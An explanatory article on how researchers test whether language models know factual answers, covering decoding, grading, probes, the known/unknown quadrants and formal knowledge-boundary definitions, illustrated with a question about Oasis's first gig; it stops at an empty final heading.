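# Taxonomies of known and unknown questions for language models

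## Background: how a language model answers a factual question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and this training adjusts billions of numbers called weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often ask them factual questions. Many of the answers are right, others are wrong but just as fluent, and occasionally the reply is that the model does not know.

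Researchers have tried to sort questions by whether a given model knows the answer and whether it can tell that it does. The most familiar scheme combines these two criteria into four quadrants of knowns and unknowns. Other schemes rely on repeated runs, multiple choice or measurements of the model's internal activity, and the same fact often gets different labels under different schemes.

The example throughout is the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis, who first played at the Manchester club on 14 August 1991. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses this question to make the point that a wrong answer alone doesn't reveal why the model got it wrong.

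### From question to answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, shows how a model can answer questions this way. Suppose the input is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue that an answer comes next. If "Charles" is the most probable token, the program adds it to the text and runs the model again, and "Darwin" should then be the most probable. The facts come from the model's weights, not from a list that the program looks up. Training stores facts in the weights because they help with prediction. For example, a model better predicts the end of a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* if its weights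 make "Virginia Woolf" probable there. Researchers call information held in the weights parametric knowledge.

The probabilities do not pick a token by themselves. The simplest rule for picking one is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The usual alternative is to draw a token at random, in proportion to its probability, so that repeated runs can give different answers. Temperature sampling adds a dial to this. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of that token becomes

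$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay as they were. Lower temperatures favor the leaders and higher ones flatten the field. Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
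| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The choice of decoding rule can decide whether a model gets a fact right. In an invented example for the Boardwalk question, the first token is "The" with probability 0.5 and "Oasis" with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "The" and then continues with "Stone Roses", which has probability 0.4 at that point. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so "The Stone Roses" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, half that of "Oasis". Greedy decoding would therefore give the wrong band every time, even though the right one is the more probable complete answer. Sampling at temperature 1 would give "Oasis" in about four runs out of ten.

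This happens in practice, though the effect is modest. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 hard questions. Greedy decoding got 21.2% right on average. Drawing 1,000 samples per question and keeping the answer with the highest overall probability raised this to 22.3%.

Researchers like greedy decoding because it should give the same answer every time for a given prompt, but on real servers the answer often varies. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 put his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The replies differed because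 computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and a server changes that order depending on how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 replies matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same kind of variation when researchers change the batch size or the number and version of the graphics chips. A one-word answer is less likely to vary than a biography, but rounding could still decide between two answers that are nearly tied in probability.

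### Prompts and reasoning

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction. A few-shot prompt first gives some example questions with their answers. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format, and even examples with wrong answers can improve results. Changing the prompt changes the model's probabilities but not its weights.

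Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect the answer a good deal. Gekhman and colleagues told two of their three models, Llama and Mistral, to output "None" if they could not answer, but also to try their best. That prompt did not work well enough on the third, Gemma, so they gave it a shorter one without the "None" option. The same model, with its weights unchanged, might reply "None" to the Boardwalk question under the first prompt and "Oasis" under the second.

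Many models can also write out reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues use the word "thinking" both for this and for prompts that ask an ordinary model to work step by step. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so the reasoning can shift the probabilities of the final answer. Their illustration reverses the example question and asks where Oasis played their first show. A model might first write that Oasis formed in Manchester, then that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that put on new bands, and then answer with the Boardwalk.

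That answer is correct but hard to interpret. The Manchester details may have helped the model retrieve a stored fact, or the model may have guessed correctly from other facts. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch thinking off when they test whether a model has a fact stored.

### Closed-book questions and grading

Almost any system could answer the Boardwalk question with a search engine, so researchers take the search engine away to test what the weights hold. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this task closed-book question answering. The model gets only the question, while in an open-book test it also gets a text to consult. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared the two on a family of small models called nanochat. Every model did far better when given a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from that model's own training data. So a model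 can't always produce information from its training data on demand.

Somebody then has to mark the answers. A dataset records a gold answer for each question, the one that counts as correct, along with any accepted variants. For this to work, as Calderon and colleagues spell out, a question needs exactly one correct answer that stays the same over time, and its wording has to be unambiguous. The Boardwalk question is shakier on this score than it looks. Sheffield had a Boardwalk too, and the Clash played their first gig in that building when it was still the Black Swan. A model that answers "the Clash" has a case, and would get no credit for it. (From here on, the club is always the one in Manchester.)

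The simplest way to grade a model's answer is to check whether it matches the gold answer character for character, after some tidying. If the gold answer is "Oasis", then "Liam Gallagher's band" fails. Gekhman and colleagues tested this method on 1,080 answers that they had labeled by hand. Exact matching caught only about a fifth of the correct answers to questions about spouses and manufacturers, 35% for authors, and 40% for record labels. It never passed a wrong answer. Its overall accuracy was still 98 to 99%, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, and a grader that rejects nearly everything will have high accuracy on such data.

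Many researchers now use a second language model to grade answers. Gekhman and colleagues used one that followed a written checklist. It accepted almost all the correct answers, but also a few wrong ones. Calderon and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, which agreed with a grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 98.2% of 4,160 responses.

Even a reliable grader needs a rule for replies that are neither right nor wrong. Calderon and colleagues run each question eight times at temperature 1 and divide the number of correct replies by the number of correct and incorrect ones, which excludes partly right answers and refusals. Three correct replies, one incorrect and four excluded give a score of 3/4. However, a model that says "I don't know" seven times and gives the correct answer, "Oasis", once gets a perfect score. Excluded replies were rare in their data, so the rule had little effect on their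 results, but it would matter a lot on a dataset where models often decline to answer.

### Hidden states, probes and AUC

Researchers can look for evidence inside the model as well as in its output. A language model is a stack of layers, and at every token each layer computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which feeds into the next layer. People can't read facts directly from these numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the hidden state. For example, they might run the model on the Boardwalk question with "Oasis" attached, then with "The Stone Roses" attached, and do the same for many other questions. They would then train the probe to estimate the probability that the attached answer is correct.

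Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions, each with one right answer and one wrong one. They kept the facts in the test out of the training set. Otherwise the probe could have learned those facts itself, and its success would not have been evidence about the model. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial developers do not give. This is one reason Calderon and colleagues work from behavior alone.

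The common measure of a probe's scores is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Gekhman and colleagues, for example, asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Of six candidate answers, two were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which gives 8 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In a ranking by the probability that Gemma would generate each answer, "BMW" came first, at 0.761, "Volvo" came second, at 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" came last. The right answer ranked higher in 3 of the 8 pairs, a score of 0.375, which is worse than guessing. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones and scored 8 out of 8.

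This measure is closely related to the AUC, but it compares answers within a single question, while an AUC normally pools the answers to all the questions in a dataset. A score that only identifies easy questions can have a high pooled AUC and still fail to separate Oasis from the Stone Roses.

### Why "does the model know this?" has no obvious test

Gemma knows who makes the Volvo B58 if we go by the probe, but not if we go by what it generates, since it would answer "BMW" about three times in four.

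The same can happen with the Boardwalk question. A model might answer "Oasis" in three runs out of eight and name other Manchester bands in the rest. It might also pick Oasis from a list of four bands, but reply that it does not know when the prompt allows it to decline. All of these observations are correct, so someone could fairly describe the fact as known, partly known or unknown, depending on which one they take as the test. A criterion for knowing is such a test, stated concretely enough to apply.

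Every simple criterion for whether a model knows an answer has a weakness. Gekhman and colleagues object to judging by a single answer, since the output varies with the phrasing of the question and the decoding rule. They add that one correct answer does not show full knowledge. For example, a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should treat both "NYC" and "New York City" as correct. A model can pass more lenient tests by luck. If it guesses blindly from a list of four bands, it will pick the right one a quarter of the time. Repeated runs help, but eight is still a small sample. A model that gives the correct answer, "Oasis", 40% of the time will get more than half of eight runs right about one time in six.

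These distinctions matter because wrong answers can need different fixes. Suppose the model wrongly answers "The Stone Roses". Its weights may hold nothing about the gig, in which case developers can train a larger model or use more data, or the user can supply a document. But the weights may also contain the fact and the question may fail to elicit it. For example, a model can correctly say where Oasis played its first gig and still fail to say which band played its first gig there. More data would do little to fix this. Calderon and colleagues suggest working on the later stages of training, or letting the model think before it answers. In the strongest models they tested, failures of this kind far outnumbered missing facts.

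Some questions have no answer. One example is how many people were in the room for that first gig, since quite possibly nobody counted. Another is which band will play its first gig at the Boardwalk next year, since the club closed in 1999. More training data or longer thinking can't produce an attendance figure that nobody recorded, and the right reply is to say that there isn't one. Like most people who build closed-book tests, Calderon and colleagues include only questions that have a correct answer, so their benchmark doesn't penalize a model for making up attendance figures.

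## The four quadrants of knowns and unknowns

Researchers draw a square with four quadrants, based on whether a model has an answer and whether it can tell. The quadrants are known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. In each name, the second word refers to whether the model has the answer, and the first refers to whether it is aware of that.

### Where the scheme came from

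An old proverb, close to a medieval Arabic epigram, already has all four cells. It sorts people by whether they know and whether they are aware of it, and it recommends shunning those who don't know and are unaware of it. In 1955 the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew a similar grid, the Johari window, to help people understand their relationships. It sorts facts about a person by whether that person is aware of them and whether others are. A blind spot, for example, is something that others can see about a person but she can't. Researchers who study language models mostly use the proverb's grid, in which one knower judges himself, but they also need a second knower, as in the Johari window, because someone outside the model has to have the right answer.

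American defense contractors were using the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" ("unk-unks") in the late 1960s. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made them famous on 12 February 2002. In CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), he answers a question about reports that no evidence linked Iraq to supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek added the missing category, unknown knowns, in 2004, describing them as beliefs that people hold but disavow. In a 2013 documentary, Rumsfeld defined unknown knowns first as things you think you know but turn out not to, and later as things you know without knowing that you do. Many researchers would call the first kind unknown unknowns.

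*Introduction to human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2021), the first chapter of a textbook by Robert Monarch, uses the grid as a guide to improving a machine learning model. Known knowns are what the model already does confidently and accurately. Known unknowns are what it can't do confidently, and developers can ask people to label more examples of those. Unknown knowns are knowledge in other trained models that developers can adapt to the task. Unknown unknowns are gaps in the model that developers can address by getting labels for unusual or underrepresented examples.

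Yin, Sun and colleagues adapted this grid to language models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). The slides for their talk of the same title (FudanNLP, 2023) show both the original and adapted grids. In the adapted grid, the cells still stand for confident predictions, non-confident predictions, latent information and gaps, but "confident answer", "uncertain answer", "potential" and "rave" replace the remedies. On their poster, Yin and colleagues describe unknown unknowns as "talking nonsense with a straight face".

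### Two axes and four cells

Yin and colleagues label their horizontal axis as the model's memory capacity for knowledge and their vertical axis as its ability to comprehend and use that knowledge. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same grid in terms of possession and awareness, which fits the names of the cells better. Possession means the model has the answer under some criterion, and awareness means it is right about whether it has the answer. The survey also objects that the grid is only conceptual and lacks a formal definition.

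Here is one question for each cell, with an invented model:

| Question and gold answer | What the model does | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Which band made the album *Definitely Maybe*? (Oasis) | Answers "Oasis" in every run and rates itself certain | Known known |
| Which drummer did Oasis replace in 1995? (Tony McCarroll) | Replies that it doesn't know, and can't pick him from a list either | Known unknown |
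| Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? (Oasis) | Replies that it doesn't know, but answers "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis first played | Unknown known |
| What was Oasis called before it was Oasis? (The Rain) | Answers "Inspiral Carpets" in every run and rates itself certain | Unknown unknown |

Awareness is different from confidence. This model is equally confident about the album and the band's old name, but only its confidence about the album is justified. Awareness means that the model answers when it has the answer and declines when it doesn't.

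The Boardwalk row also depends on using two tests of whether the model has the answer, which give different results. If only direct answers to the question counted, Boardwalk would be a known unknown, like the drummer example.

### One name, several meanings

Yin and colleagues study whether a model is aware of its own ignorance, which they call self-knowledge and describe as the ratio of known unknowns to unknown unknowns. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, instead use "known unknown" to mean a question that people know they can't answer, such as how many planets there are in the universe. Their definition doesn't depend on the model's reply. The planets question is a known unknown even if a model confidently answers "eight", but the drummer question is not, because plenty of people remember Tony McCarroll.

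Yin and colleagues mix the two readings. They define the quadrant by the model's ignorance, but the unknowns in their dataset, SelfAware, are questions nobody can answer. For the knowns, they chose questions answerable from Wikipedia, reasoning that models trained on Wikipedia plausibly have the knowledge. Yet GPT-4, the best model they tested, answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly. If it had said it didn't know the answers to the rest, it would have lost marks even though it was right about what it didn't know.

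Definitions of unknown knowns vary even more. In Monarch's textbook, they are knowledge outside the model that the developers are trying to improve. For Yin and colleagues, they are knowledge that a model holds but fails to use, and they suggest that prompting the model to reason step by step can help it use some of that knowledge. The 2024 survey narrows this to facts that a model gives under some wordings of a question and not others. For Amayuelas and colleagues, unknown knowns are things we understand but are not aware of, such as how to tell the stomach to digest. That is closer to a bodily skill than to a fact, and it's hard to see what a language model's equivalent would be.

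*Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, by Han, Dong and Demartini, uses "unknown unknowns" for wrong predictions that a model makes with high confidence. Manning's *Active learning*, which introduces a later part of Monarch's textbook, likewise connects gaps in a model's knowledge with places where it might be confident but wrong. The "Inspiral Carpets" answer, a confident mistake about a famous band, fits this usage well. It would hardly count under *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (2026), which reserves the term for questions outside what a model represents at all, such as those that combine two fields in ways absent from the training data.

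*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) equates unknown unknowns with Knightian uncertainty, an economist's term for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. But a language model gives some probability to every possible text, including answers that nobody thought of. The paper points out that this turns unknown unknowns into unknown knowns, since they become very rare outputs. By that standard, the invented model has an unknown known about the band's old name because it must give "The Rain" some tiny probability, though such a small probability hardly counts as knowledge. The 2024 survey leaves the cell undefined, on the grounds that researchers have hardly explored it.

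### The quadrants as behavior

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) defined the quadrants so that a program could count the questions in each. They sampled ten responses to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model. They counted a response as correct if it contained the gold answer, and a question as known only if all ten responses were correct. By this criterion, 45.05% of the 11,313 trivia questions in the test set were known.

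They then trained several versions of the model to decline the questions it didn't know, and tested them on new questions, mostly with greedy decoding. The reply determines the cell, sometimes together with the earlier label. The shares below are for a version that they trained directly on example replies:

| Reply | Earlier label | Cell | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Ignored | Known known | 28.57% |
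| Wrong answer | Ignored | Unknown unknown | 6.00% |
| Declines | Unknown | Known unknown | 46.19% |
| Declines | Known | Unknown known | 19.24% |

The quadrants use two different tests of whether the model knows the answer, so they aren't a simple cross between correctness and willingness to answer. If the model answers, it counts as knowing only if that single answer is correct. If it declines, there is no answer to grade, so the test uses its ten responses from before the training instead.

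The two tests disagree on a fair number of questions. The trained model declined 19.24% of the test set despite a "known" label, so it answered at most the other 25.81% with that label. But 28.57% of the test set ended up as known knowns, so at least 2.76% of the test set, or about 310 questions, must have been known knowns labeled "unknown".

Suppose the original model had answered "Oasis" to the Boardwalk question in nine runs out of ten, so that the label was "unknown". If the trained model then answers "Oasis", the question becomes a known known, and if it declines, a known unknown. The quadrants therefore treat the model as having the fact only if it answers. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same quadrants to models that answer questions about images, and states that a correct answer is a known known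 regardless of the earlier label. But it counts a fact as known if at least seven of ten responses are correct, so declining the Boardwalk question would be an unknown known, and therefore a mistake.

Cheng and colleagues' diagram shows how easy it is to confuse awareness with confidence. Its caption defines the "Known" row as what the AI believes it knows. Taken literally, this would make a known unknown something the AI wrongly believes it knows, which is the opposite of the definition inside the cell. The counting rules follow the cell's definition.

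Their main score, the truthful rate, is the sum of the known knowns and known unknowns rates. A program that declined every question would score 54.95% on the trivia test, well below their best version's 78.96%. But on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the original model knew only 24.65% of the answers by the ten-out-of-ten criterion, so declining everything would score 75.35%, above their best version's 72.30%. A high truthful rate is therefore weak evidence of awareness when most of the questions are labeled unknown.

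### Awareness needs its own measurement

Cheng and colleagues searched the original model's responses for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure" and found very few. Judged by this behavior, nearly everything the model didn't know was an unknown unknown. They then added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The weights were unchanged, but 29.58% of the test questions became known unknowns. The instruction may have made the model check what it knew, or the model may already have had some sense of its limits that the original prompt didn't elicit.

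Song and colleagues found something similar with LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Before any extra training, known unknowns made up 1.8% of the test set with a plain prompt and 12.4% with a prompt that included examples. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.8% to 45.5%. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) also reports sharp differences between languages in how often a model responds that it doesn't know an answer. In Arabic, Llama-3.1 did so for 51.5% of the questions it couldn't answer. The size of the unknown-unknown cell partly reflects how readily a model declines to answer in a given setting, so a wrong answer alone is poor evidence that the model had no internal sign that it lacked the answer.

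Declining to answer is also only one possible sign of awareness. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) includes confidence indicators, which a model can attach to an answer. For example, a model might reply "Oasis, but I'm only 40% sure". If it is right in 40% of such cases, its self-assessment is accurate, but the grid has no obvious place for it because it only partly knows the answer.

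A model can also possess a fact to a greater or lesser degree, which a strict cut-off hides. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten gives ten correct answers in a row only about 35% of the time. Cheng and colleagues' criterion would therefore usually label that fact unknown, while Song and colleagues' cut-off of seven would label it known about 99% of the time.

### Whose knowledge?

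After Rumsfeld's remark, a reporter asked him whether the matter at hand was an unknown unknown, and he refused to say. An unknown that someone can identify is already a known unknown, so he could hardly have said yes. Amayuelas and colleagues ran into the same problem when they needed an example of an unknown unknown for humanity as a whole, and they used how gravity works "before it was discovered". Finding examples for a language model is much easier, because a grader with the gold answers can list the model's unknown unknowns without the model being aware of them.

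So a question's quadrant means little unless we specify the knower. The number of people at Oasis's first gig is a known unknown for anyone who has looked for a count and found none, but an unknown unknown for a model that confidently replies "about 200". We also have to specify a date when the knower is humanity, as the gravity example shows, and a version when it is a model.

The 2024 survey is inconsistent about whose knowledge it means when it maps its categories onto the grid. Its known unknowns include both facts that a particular model lacks and things nobody knows, but neither category requires the model to be aware that it doesn't know the answer. The attendance question would count as a known unknown even if the model made up a figure.

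## Formal definitions of a knowledge boundary

The quadrants don't specify how to test whether a model knows a fact. Two groups have proposed formulas for this, and both assume that a question about a fact can be phrased in many ways. A model may answer some phrasings correctly and others incorrectly, so its knowledge boundary, the line between what it is considered to know and what it isn't, depends on whether it has to answer every phrasing correctly or only one.

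### Every phrasing or only one

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model might fail to complete "Obama is a ___ by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a ___". A score from any one prompt is therefore a lower bound on what the model knows. They raised accuracy on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts.

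Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, built a definition on the same idea. (Their lead author, Xunjian Yin, is not the Yin behind the adapted quadrants.) They represent a fact $k$ by a set $Q_k$ of questions that all ask for it and a set $A_k$ of accepted answers. $P(a \mid q, \Theta)$ is the probability that the model $\Theta$ gives the answer $a$ to the question $q$, and the threshold $\epsilon$ is above 0.5 and at most 1. Within the universe $U$ of all conceivable knowledge, they define

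$$K^A = \{k \in U \mid P(a \mid q, \Theta) > \epsilon \text{ for all } q \in Q_k \text{ and all } a \in A_k\}$$

$$K^U = \{k \in U \mid P(a \mid q, \Theta) < \epsilon \text{ for all } q \in Q_k \text{ and all } a \in A_k\}$$

Prompt-agnostic knowledge, $K^A$, is what the model gets right under every phrasing. Prompt-sensitive knowledge, $K^S$, is what it gets right under some phrasings but not others, and unanswerable knowledge, $K^U$, is what it gets right under none. Only unanswerable knowledge lies outside the boundary, so a fact is inside if the model gets it right under at least one phrasing.

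Here are three phrasings of the Boardwalk question, with invented probabilities:

| | Phrasing | Probability of "Oasis" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | 0.55 |
| B | At the Boardwalk club, which famous band made its live debut? | 0.65 |
| C | Which famous Manchester band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.6, phrasings B and C pass and A fails, so the fact is prompt-sensitive. The same fact would be prompt-agnostic at a threshold of 0.51 and unanswerable at 0.9, with no change to the model.

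With a threshold above 0.5, greedy decoding can't miss an answer that passes, the way it missed "Oasis" when that answer had a probability of only 0.4. If a whole answer has a probability above 0.5, each of its tokens must too, because multiplying by a probability never increases a number. Each token is then the most probable at its step, so greedy decoding selects it. A threshold of exactly 1, the top of the range, would leave no fact prompt-agnostic, because no probability exceeds 1.

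*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applies the contrast between "some" and "all" to test scores. It reports how often at least one paraphrase of a question gets a correct answer and how often all of them do, alongside accuracy on the original wording. In the example, with a threshold of 0.6, the Boardwalk fact would count towards the first score but not the second.

### Searching for a phrasing that works

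Nobody can try every phrasing, so Yin and colleagues use a program to search for a good one. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The program starts with the embeddings of an ordinary question and adjusts them slightly, up to 25 times, to make the gold answer more probable. The adjusted embeddings rarely match real tokens, so whenever one comes close enough to a real token's embedding, the program replaces it with that embedding.

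At each step the program tries to reduce

$$\Phi(X) = L(X, A) + \lambda_1 R(X, Q) + \lambda_2\, \delta(X)$$

where $X$ is the current prompt, $Q$ the original question and $A$ the gold answer. $L$ is small when the answer is probable anywhere in the model's output, which lets the model write something else first. $R$ is the distance between the model's hidden states for the new prompt and for the original question. It penalizes prompts that drift away from the question's meaning. $\delta$ measures how far the embeddings are from real tokens, and the two $\lambda$s set the weight of each penalty.

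The penalty on meaning matters because the search is given the answer, and without such a limit it can make a model output almost anything. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), prompts of at most ten tokens could make a model output the true next token of a Wikipedia passage over 97% of the time and, at least 85% of the time, any of the 75 tokens it had rated most likely. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether optimized prompts pick up facts from the data used to find them. If they do, a correct output no longer shows what the model had stored. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) notes that such prompts can even retrieve facts from models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

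Yin and colleagues checked for this with false statements, such as that Adobe created IBM Connections. A fair search should rarely find a prompt that elicits "Adobe". They compared their search with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that adds a few freely chosen tokens to the question. The table gives the share of statements for which each method got the target answer:

| Model | True facts: one phrasing | True facts: any phrasing in the dataset | True facts: their search | False statements: their search | False statements: AutoPrompt |
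|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 (7B) | 34.43% | 54.78% | 71.36% | 3.41% | 88.35% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 34.19% | 54.97% | 69.63% | 3.50% | 33.09% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 23.23% | 40.78% | 55.95% | 4.82% | 85.67% |
| GPT-2 (774M) | 9.27% | 18.18% | 47.68% | 2.81% | 92.38% |

The search doesn't force arbitrary answers on a model, but it could still give hints. For example, it changed the prompt "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", whose answer is "indigo", to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". A model that had never learned what the plant yields could then guess indigo. The test with false statements wouldn't detect this, because a hint towards the true answer doesn't help a model reach a false one. Phrasing C has the same weakness, since it adds that the band is from Manchester, and Oasis is an obvious guess for a famous Manchester band. With a threshold of 0.7, C is the only phrasing that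 passes, so whether the fact is inside the boundary depends on whether C counts as the same question.

Three students compared 200 of the new prompts with the originals and judged that 80.5% to 86.2% kept their meaning, depending on the model, with 83.3% for LLaMA2. If we discard the other sixth of LLaMA2's successes, its success rate falls from 71.36% to about 59%, still above the 54.78% from the dataset's own phrasings. So the search probably finds facts that ordinary paraphrases miss, but fewer than the unadjusted rate implies.

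These are small, old models, but newer ones are still sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options in multiple-choice tests, attributed a substantial fraction of errors to the wording, and found similar behavior in frontier models.

### Three nested boundaries

Yin and colleagues define a single boundary for a given model. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* defines three, each inside the next. The outward boundary contains the facts that a model gets right under every phrasing tested. The parametric boundary contains the facts it would get right under at least one possible phrasing, which the survey takes to mean that they are stored in the weights. The universal boundary contains everything that humans know and can express as questions and answers.

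In the survey's notation, $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of all knowledge that humans have, and $Q_k$ is now a set of pairs, each made up of a question and its answer. $\hat{Q}_k$ is the part of $Q_k$ that researchers have tested, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The three boundaries separate four types of knowledge $k \in \mathcal{K}$:

| Type | Condition | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$ for all $(q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k$ | Inside the outward boundary |
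| Prompt-sensitive known | $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$ for some $(q,a) \in Q_k$, and $P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon$ for some $(q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k$ | Between outward and parametric |
| Model-specific unknown | $P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon$ for all $(q,a) \in Q_k$ | Between parametric and universal |
| Model-agnostic unknown | $Q_k = \emptyset$ (there are no pairs) | Outside the universal boundary |

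The main change from Yin and colleagues' scheme is that "prompt-agnostic" now refers only to the tested phrasings. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a researcher tests only phrasings B and C of the Boardwalk question. Both pass, so the fact is prompt-agnostic. Adding phrasing A, which fails, makes it prompt-sensitive. The outward boundary therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people have tested, which is why the survey draws it as an irregular line.

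### Where the formulas go wrong

Both sets of formulas have trouble with facts that have more than one correct answer. Suppose a model is asked where the Empire State Building is and replies "NYC" with probability 0.5 and "New York City" with probability 0.48. The model is right 98% of the time, but neither reply passes a threshold of 0.6, so the fact counts as unanswerable if the model does the same under every phrasing. Two different complete replies can't both have a probability above 0.5, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Under Yin and colleagues' definition, which requires every accepted answer to pass, no fact with two accepted answers can therefore be prompt-agnostic.

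Merging the accepted answers and adding up their probabilities solves this problem, giving 0.98 here. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues already accept any one of the correct answers, which is more lenient than their formula. The survey doesn't specify its threshold, but lowering it below 0.5 is a poor solution because a wrong answer could then be more probable than a right one that passes.

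The survey's formulas also don't work for questions that nobody can answer. They draw all four types from $\mathcal{K}$, the knowledge that humans have, so model-agnostic unknowns would have to be things that humans both know and don't know. For example, if nobody counted the attendance at Oasis's first gig, that number isn't in $\mathcal{K}$ and so has no type.

Letting $\mathcal{K}$ include unknown facts, as Yin and colleagues' universe $U$ does, creates another problem. The attendance question has no correct answer to pair with it, so $Q_k$ is empty, and a condition on "all pairs" holds trivially when there are no pairs. The attendance figure would then be a model-agnostic unknown, a model-specific unknown and prompt-agnostic known knowledge at the same time. The survey's ACL 2025 version states in words that $Q_k$ is non-empty for model-specific unknowns, but its formula omits this. To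 repair the scheme, $\mathcal{K}$ has to include unknown facts, and the first and third conditions have to require at least one pair. For prompt-agnostic knowledge, that pair has to be tested, or every untested fact would count as known.

The survey's example of a model-agnostic unknown is the question of when Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars. This doesn't fit the definition either, because people know that he never did. The question has a false premise, which is a different problem from missing knowledge.

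The nested boundaries also leave no room for something that a model knows and humans don't. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* acknowledges in its limitations that such cases may exist, but assumes that models generally stay within human knowledge. When a model proves a new theorem, for example, the proof is outside the universal boundary until somebody reads it.

### One success and many failures

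A researcher can show that a fact lies inside the parametric boundary by finding one phrasing that elicits it. Showing that it lies outside would mean ruling out an unlimited number of phrasings. Repeated failures make it less likely that the model has the fact, but they can't prove that it doesn't. The reverse holds for prompt-agnostic knowledge in Yin and colleagues' strict sense, which one failure refutes and no finite number of successes can prove.

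With one phrasing per fact, 65.57% of the facts looked unknown to LLaMA2. Trying all the phrasings in the dataset reduced this to 45.22%, and the search reduced it to 28.64%. The search may still have missed some facts the model knows, because it makes small changes to an existing question and stops after 25 rounds.

The same caution applies to *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. It reports that 91% to 98% of its unknown facts never yielded the gold answer in eight samples, and concludes from this that the unknown facts are missing from the models. All eight samples used the same wording of the question. Repeated runs help estimate the probability of an answer under one phrasing but reveal little about other phrasings.

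A single success is also weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the model may have guessed correctly or the phrasing may have helped it. The survey's examples of phrasings include instructions to think step by step and passages of misinformation placed before the question. If a phrasing can include that much extra text, it could also include a passage that gives the answer, which would put nearly everything inside the parametric boundary.

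### What the quadrants lose in translation

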